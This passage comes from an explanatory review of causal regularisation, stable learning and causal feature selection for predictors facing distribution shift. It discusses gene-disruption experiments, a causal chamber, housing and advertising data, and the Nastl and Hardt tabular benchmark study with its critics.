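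Real experiments usually change only a few variables at a time. Berarducci and colleagues used data from experiments that disrupted individual genes in human cells to predict the activity of one gene from that of nine others. They trained on 11,485 cells without a targeted disruption and 1,120 cells with one of four disruptions, then tested on 417 other disruptions. This is a demanding test of robustness, but it can't show which coefficients are causal, because the error after each disruption depends on which genes the disruption affects and how strongly.

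The choice of summary mattered here too. Least squares had the lower error in about 75% of the test environments, but mostly by small amounts, while the regularised method had larger gains in fewer of them.

Physical systems with known causes fall between simulation and field data. Berarducci and colleagues also used a "causal chamber", a laboratory device for testing causal methods. In its light tunnel, an experimenter controls a light source, LEDs and two polarisers, and sensors record the result. The outcome was the infrared reading at one sensor. Five of the 17 inputs are direct causes: the main light's three colour settings and two nearby LEDs.

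They fitted their method to each of the 1,378 possible pairs of 53 environments and tested whether each input contributed to the prediction. They summarised the results with two standard measures, sensitivity (the share of true causes that a method selects) and specificity (the share of other inputs that it leaves out). The table covers the 857 pairs for which the tuning procedure chose a nonzero penalty, because with a zero penalty the method is the same as least squares.

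| Measure | Least squares | Causal regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.647 | 0.637 |
| Specificity | 0.641 | 0.681 |
| Share of selected inputs that are causes | 0.440 | 0.475 |

Both methods found just over three of the five causes on average, and fewer than half of the inputs they selected were causes. Causal regularisation made slightly fewer false selections. Berarducci and colleagues report an extremely small p-value for this difference, but each environment appears in 52 pairs, so the results aren't independent and the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

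This is also an easy case for least squares, as they point out, because the infrared reading doesn't affect any of the inputs. A harder test would use an outcome that does, like the laboratory's reading of severity.

### Tuning without data from the test environment

Almost every method in this field has a setting, such as a radius, a penalty or a limit on the weights, that determines how much training accuracy it gives up. Choosing this setting by ordinary cross-validation can defeat the purpose of the method, because the setting that performs best on unshifted data often provides no protection.

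For house prices, Shen and colleagues tuned their comparison methods only on houses built between 1900 and 1919. This keeps later periods out of the tuning, but it selects penalties that suit the earliest period.

We have more options with several training environments. Suppose the training laboratories have τ = 1 and τ = 4, and we want to choose the weight b on the reading for a future laboratory that turns out to have τ = 9.

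| How we choose b | b | Risk at τ = 1 | Risk at τ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk at τ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| Lowest average error over both | 0.29 | 0.59 | 1.24 |
| Lowest worst-environment error | 0.20 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Lowest stability error | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Lowest risk at τ = 9 (needs future data) | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

Minimising the worst-environment error works fairly well here because the new laboratory differs from the old ones in the same way they differ from each other. Minimising the stability error gives the causal predictor only because we fixed the two weights to sum to one. Without that restriction, a predictor that always outputs zero would have an equally low stability error. The last row shows why results are too optimistic when researchers tune on the test environment. Tuning this way requires already having outcomes from the place where the predictor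 will be used.

The gene data illustrate the earlier objection that Berarducci and colleagues' choice of γ depends on the amount of data and not on future shifts. Their procedure gave γ = 1.93 with all the training cells but only 0.28 with 100 cells from each environment, although the possible future shifts were the same.

An analyst could also use the measures for a single data set, for example by choosing the setting with the lowest loss over a stated range of testing policies. The analyst must still judge which shifts are plausible, but can state that judgement in terms a doctor can dispute. A range used to compare methods should not simply copy the uncertainty set of one of them, because the method trained on that set would have an unfair advantage.

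## Which kind of predictor does better on real data?

Nobody knows the true model behind house prices or voting, so most experiments on real data test robustness by comparing prediction errors in new environments. A few test agreement with the true model by checking whether a method selects the right inputs, which requires some outside knowledge of what causes the outcome.

### House prices and advertisements

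The early papers on stable learning report good results on real data, in test environments that the researchers chose. Shen and colleagues predicted house prices in King County from 16 characteristics, training on houses built between 1900 and 1919 and testing on six building periods up to 2015. Their reweighting method, SRDO, had the lowest average error, and its error varied least between periods. It clearly beat least squares and four penalised regressions in the last four periods and roughly matched them in the first two. Least squares did worst overall.

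This is an unusual test of robustness. All the houses were sold between May 2014 and May 2015, so the environments differ in the kind of house on sale, not in market conditions. The year of construction was also one of the 16 inputs. A linear model therefore had to apply a slope learned from houses built over two decades to houses up to 96 years newer than any in training. If that slope is wrong by $1,000 a year, that error alone misprices the newest houses by $96,000. SRDO may have won by estimating this one coefficient better, which would be little evidence that it found the stable relations in general.

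The five baselines also included no method designed for distribution shift. Liu and colleagues partly filled this gap by comparing stable adversarial training with ordinary DRO on the same split.

The other test used data from September 2015 on whether users of the Chinese app WeChat liked or disliked the advertisements they saw. Each user had 56 features, including age, gender, number of friends and type of phone. Shen and colleagues expected age to affect people's interests, so they divided the users into five age groups. They trained the models on users in their twenties and tested them on every group. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen liked advertisement a higher score than a disliked one.

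All the methods generally did worse on the other age groups. SRDO helped most where the shift was large, but its overall advantage was moderate. Shen and colleagues suggest this is because the inputs were less collinear than in the housing data, so there was less coefficient bias to remove. This explanation fits their theory, but they offered it after seeing the result. Age is an input here too, so the training data contain no one like the older users, and reweighting people in their twenties cannot make up for that.

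### Causal features against all features

Methods built for new environments soon did less well in larger comparisons. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found in 2020 that none of the methods they tried on images systematically beat ordinary training, and Gardner and colleagues reported similar results for tabular data in 2023. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt asked whether a model predicts better in a new environment if all its inputs are causes of the outcome.

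They used 16 classification tasks on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Fourteen came from TableShift, the benchmark that Gardner and colleagues had built, and Nastl and Hardt kept its environments. For each task they sorted the features by hand, after consulting published research, government sources and a medical practitioner:

- A causal feature almost certainly affects the outcome, and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it.
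- The arguably causal features include all the causal ones. They also include features that the outcome may affect in return, and features whose effect is plausible but uncertain.
- An anti-causal feature is almost certainly affected by the outcome, and it is hard to argue for an effect in the other direction.

One task is to predict whether someone has been diagnosed with diabetes, with racial groups as the environments. The four causal features are education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity, diet and exercise are only arguably causal, because a diagnosis also changes how people live. High blood pressure and heart disease are anti-causal, like the laboratory reading in the earlier examples.

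The number of features in each set varies a great deal, as six of the tasks show.

| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Unemployment | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 | none |
| Childhood lead | 7 | 6 | 5 | none |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | none |

Nastl and Hardt then trained about 42,000 models, from boosted decision trees to neural networks for tabular data, and tuned each one on data from the training environments. In all 16 tasks, up to the margin of error, the models with all the features had the highest accuracy in both the training and the new environments. The models with the arguably causal features came next, and those with the causal features came last.

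Models with only causal features were less accurate, and their accuracy generally did not hold up better in a new environment. In seven tasks, they lost significantly more accuracy than models with all the features. They had the smaller loss in only one task, hospital mortality, where the model mostly predicted the more common outcome for everyone. Like the predictor that always outputs zero, it had similar errors across environments because it had learned almost nothing.

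The causal sets were at a disadvantage because the strict definition left so few features. In seven of the 16 tasks, the causal models essentially predicted the majority class. The arguably causal set is a fairer comparison. In 15 tasks, its loss of accuracy was indistinguishable from that of the full feature set, so the added features did not make the models detectably more fragile.

Five tasks had anti-causal features. Predictors that used only these features did no better than a constant prediction in the training environments, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new environment. But adding anti-causal features to the causal or arguably causal ones improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks. Adding the laboratory reading likewise improved accuracy when the new laboratory was precise enough.

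Nastl and Hardt also tried five methods that look for invariant relations, including invariant risk minimisation, on the eight tasks with enough training environments. None improved on an ordinary model trained on the arguably causal features. The study tests the practical version of Cui and Zhang's claim, that knowing the causes is enough for robustness. It doesn't directly test stable learning, because none of the methods they tried reweights cases to make the inputs independent.

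#### Could the features be misclassified?

Any such sorting contains mistakes, so Nastl and Hardt checked how much their results depended on it. They removed single features from the causal sets, added single features to the arguably causal sets, and drew 500 random sets of features for each task. With a few exceptions in one task, no set clearly did better than using all the features. The childhood lead task has seven features and therefore only 127 possible sets, so the random draws must have covered most of them. For hospital mortality, 500 draws cover only a tiny fraction of the possible sets.

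The exceptions were in ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether a student answers a question correctly. Every feature set that did better left out the skill the question tested, such as rounding. That skill is almost certainly a cause of the answer, so here removing a cause improved prediction in a new environment, a result Nastl and Hardt don't explain.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) raise a deeper objection in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*. They looked at plots from Nastl and Hardt's appendix that show how much each feature's relation to the outcome changes between environments, choosing three tasks in which causal features had done especially badly. Many of the features labelled causal or arguably causal had the largest changes, including place of birth and race in the income task, and age in a task about public health insurance. For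 many of the other features, the relation barely changed.

Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the labels are wrong or that unmeasured variables confound the relations. In either case, the study would not test the theory, which concerns causes whose relation to the outcome stays fixed. If they are right, it is unsurprising that all the features together did better, since they included many stable ones that the causal sets left out.

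The part about stable non-causal features is convincing. The plots are weaker evidence of wrong labels, because one feature's relation to the outcome can change even when every label is right. Suppose Y = X1 + X2 + noise in every state, and both causes have variance 1. If their correlation is 0.5 in one state and zero in another, the slope of Y on X1 alone is 1.5 in the first and 1 in the second, even though the mechanism is the same. The theory implies invariance for the outcome given all its causes together, and a separate value for each feature can't show whether that holds.

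Machlanski and colleagues also say that Nastl and Hardt should have checked whether each feature was stable before including it. That would be a reasonable way to build a predictor, but it would test selecting features by their observed stability rather than by causal knowledge. Some of the random sets must have left out unstable features, yet almost none did better than the full set.

A simulation by Machlanski and colleagues shows when a causal predictor should win. The outcome is

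Y = ax + s(b·r) + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r is a vector of other features and s is the strength of their relation to Y. Training uses s = 1. A model with all the features did better when s stayed at 1, and a model with x alone did better when s became −1.

To find where the two models have equal risk, let v be the variance of b·r, and suppose r is unrelated to x and the noise has variance 1. The model with all the features then has risk 1 + (1 − s)²v, and the model with x alone has risk 1 + s²v. These are equal at s = 1/2, so the other features become harmful once they lose more than half of their relation to the outcome, even without a complete reversal. The equation that generates Y includes r, so on a literal reading the features in r are causes too and the simulation shows a changed mechanism, but the calculation is the same either way.

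The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Nastl and Hardt say that their results are consistent with causal theory, but that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data like these. Machlanski and colleagues say much the same about the assumptions and warn against reducing causality to a rule for choosing features. The remaining dispute is about who has to produce evidence. Nastl and Hardt ask supporters of causal methods for real benchmarks where those methods succeed, and the objections don't include any.

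Nastl and Hardt name some candidates, including predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital and predicting hospital mortality after a change in the clinical record system. They also cite promising results by Salaudeen and Koyejo on two image data sets, one for classifying wild animals and one for telling urban from non-urban examples.

### Why ordinary training is hard to beat

Nastl and Hardt offer a simple explanation for their result. If the environments are reweightings of one another, the classifier with the fewest errors in one also has the fewest in every other. Boosted trees often come close to that classifier on tabular data with few features, so a robust or causal method can do little better.

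The explanation holds only if the weights depend on the inputs alone, which makes the shift a covariate shift. Otherwise, the best guess for the same inputs can change. Suppose 60% of the people with some combination of inputs have the outcome, so the best guess for them is "yes". If the ratio of people without the outcome to people with it triples in this group in the new environment, the share with the outcome falls to 0.6/(0.6 + 1.2), or 33%, and the best guess becomes "no".

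Under a covariate shift, even the best possible classifier can lose accuracy. Suppose it correctly classifies 90% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones, and no model could do better on either. If the share of easy cases drops from 80% to 20%, its accuracy falls from 84% to 66%. A large drop in a new environment therefore does not prove that a model relied on a spurious correlation, and replacing its inputs with causal ones would not prevent the drop.

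Accuracy also hides many changes in P(Y | X). If the probability of the outcome falls from 0.9 in one environment to 0.6 in another, the best guess is "yes" in both, but a predicted probability of 0.9 would be badly wrong in the second. Nastl and Hardt scored all 16 tasks by yes-or-no accuracy, so their result shows that whatever changed rarely made the causal features the better basis for a guess, not that P(Y | X) was constant. The result is less reassuring for someone who needs accurate probabilities, such as a doctor weighing a risky treatment.

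Causal relations themselves probably vary too. Nastl and Hardt point to research on schools in which smaller classes improved results much more in Tennessee than in California. Such variation violates the assumption of a fixed mechanism, which both stable learning and the guarantee for the causal predictor depend on.

*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives two further reasons why ordinary training often beats invariance methods on realistic benchmarks. The training environments usually don't contain enough information to identify the invariant features, and even when they do, a model restricted to those features may predict poorly in the particular environment where someone wants to use it. Both problems arose in the laboratory example.

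Their own method uses a small number of labelled cases from the new environment. Partial causal knowledge can narrow the possible sets of features to a few candidates, though rarely to one. In their example, a model predicts skin cancer from two groups of causes and two groups of symptoms. The new population has a different range of skin tones, which is known to change the first group of symptoms and may change the second. The candidates are the causes alone and the causes plus the second group of symptoms. The analyst trains a predictor for each candidate on the plentiful old data, then uses the new cases to choose between them.

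Whether this works depends on the margin, the difference in risk between the best candidate and the others in the new environment. For linear regression with enough old data and a limited shift in the inputs, Kostin and colleagues prove that a margin of order

log(number of candidates) / (number of labelled new cases)

is enough. With two candidates and 100 new cases, that is roughly 0.01 times a constant. Ordinary cross-validation may need a margin nearer 0.1, so they use a more careful procedure that combines the candidates and repeatedly discards the poor ones. If the margin is too small, no algorithm can reliably find the better candidate, although the wrong choice then costs little.

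Learning a linear model with d inputs to within an excess risk of ε takes a number of cases proportional to d/ε if only the new cases are used. In favourable conditions, using the candidates reduces this to a number proportional to d. With 50 inputs and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, the number of cases needed falls from 5,000 to 50.

Larger shifts tend to produce larger margins, so causal knowledge is most useful when the new environment is very different. This agrees with the results on tabular benchmarks, where the shifts seem to have been too mild for the causal features to help. With labelled cases from the new environment, the analyst no longer needs protection against the worst case and can aim for the lowest risk there. *Causality-oriented robustness* takes a similar approach with a version of DRIG that uses data from the new environment to choose its penalties.

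### Disrupted genes

Environments in biology can differ much more sharply because experimenters create them. Two papers from 2026 use the gene-disruption data mentioned earlier, which come from human retinal cells called RPE1, and both follow an analysis in *Causality-oriented robustness*.

Berarducci and colleagues compared least squares with their regularised method in 417 new environments. After training on all the available cells, least squares had the lower error in about 75% of them. When they trained on only 100 cells from each of the two training environments, that fell to 95 environments, or 23%, and the regularised method removed some of the largest errors.

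They attribute the success of least squares on the full data to the many test environments that resembled the training data. By their approximate classification, 121 environments lay within the average second moments of the two training environments, and another 77 lay within the larger set that the chosen penalty covers. But least squares won in about 314 environments, so at least 193 of its wins were outside the first group and at least 116 were outside both. Similarity to the training data therefore can't fully explain its success.

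These wins are consistent with the method's guarantee, which concerns only the highest risk over a set of distributions. The guarantee doesn't apply to the 219 environments outside the larger set.

The 23% figure for 100 cells is also harder to interpret than it seems. The method won more often there with a much smaller tuned penalty, which provides less robustness. Berarducci and colleagues attribute this to sampling noise, which affects least squares more when data are scarce. If so, much of the benefit came from steadier estimates and would be available without any shift. All 417 comparisons also involve the same two fitted predictors, so an unusual sample of 200 cells could move most of the comparisons in the same direction. Repeating the exercise with many samples would show how often that happens.

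Yang and colleagues judged predictors by their worst-case error instead of by the number of environments in which each did best. They report that the lowest worst-case error in most settings came from combining DRIG, which uses the differences between real environments, with their own penalty, which uses synthetic environments made by reweighting.

The two papers are compatible. With plenty of training data, least squares can be the better choice for most disruptions, while a robust method limits the error on the few that change the cell most. A biologist screening hundreds of genes might care about the typical error, and one who will act on a single prediction might care more about the largest errors. Neither result is evidence for or against the causal predictor, which neither paper could test because nobody knows the true coefficients linking these genes.

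### Finding the causes

In the light tunnel, where the causes are known, the regularised method does only slightly better than least squares, judged by the number of inputs wrongly selected. Twelve of the 17 inputs are not direct causes of the infrared reading. Across the 857 pairs of environments with a nonzero penalty, least squares wrongly selected about 4.3 of these 12 on average, and the regularised method about 3.8.

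The two methods are identical in the other 521 pairs, so the gain in specificity drops from 4 percentage points to about 2.5 when averaged over all 1,378 pairs.

Because the data include all five direct causes and the outcome affects none of the inputs, tests at the 5% level would wrongly select only about 0.6 of the 12 non-causes on average if the model and its standard errors were correct. One likely reason for the high number of false selections is that the model is misspecified. It gives each input its own curve but allows no interactions between them, so an input that isn't a cause can stand in for a missing term, as the software flag did in the pharmacy example. Stable learning was designed for this problem, and the tunnel would be a good place to test its weights.

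*Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) reports a comparable check on six real data sets, including one on health care use in which the type of insurance defines the environments. It compares a learner that builds its predictions from a few simple rules with a version that looks for rules that hold across environments. Searching for invariance seems to help. With models of ten features, the invariant version found more causal features than the original on four data sets and the same number on one. It also beat random selection on four of the six, while the original did so on two.

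Causal discovery algorithms did worse on Nastl and Hardt's tasks. Invariant causal prediction returned causes in only one of the six tasks where they ran it. The PC algorithm, which infers causal directions from patterns of conditional independence, returned causes in four of 14. For unemployment, it listed weeks worked in the past year as a cause, although losing a job is surely what reduces the weeks worked. Whenever these algorithms did return causes, models trained on them predicted worse than those trained on the arguably causal features.
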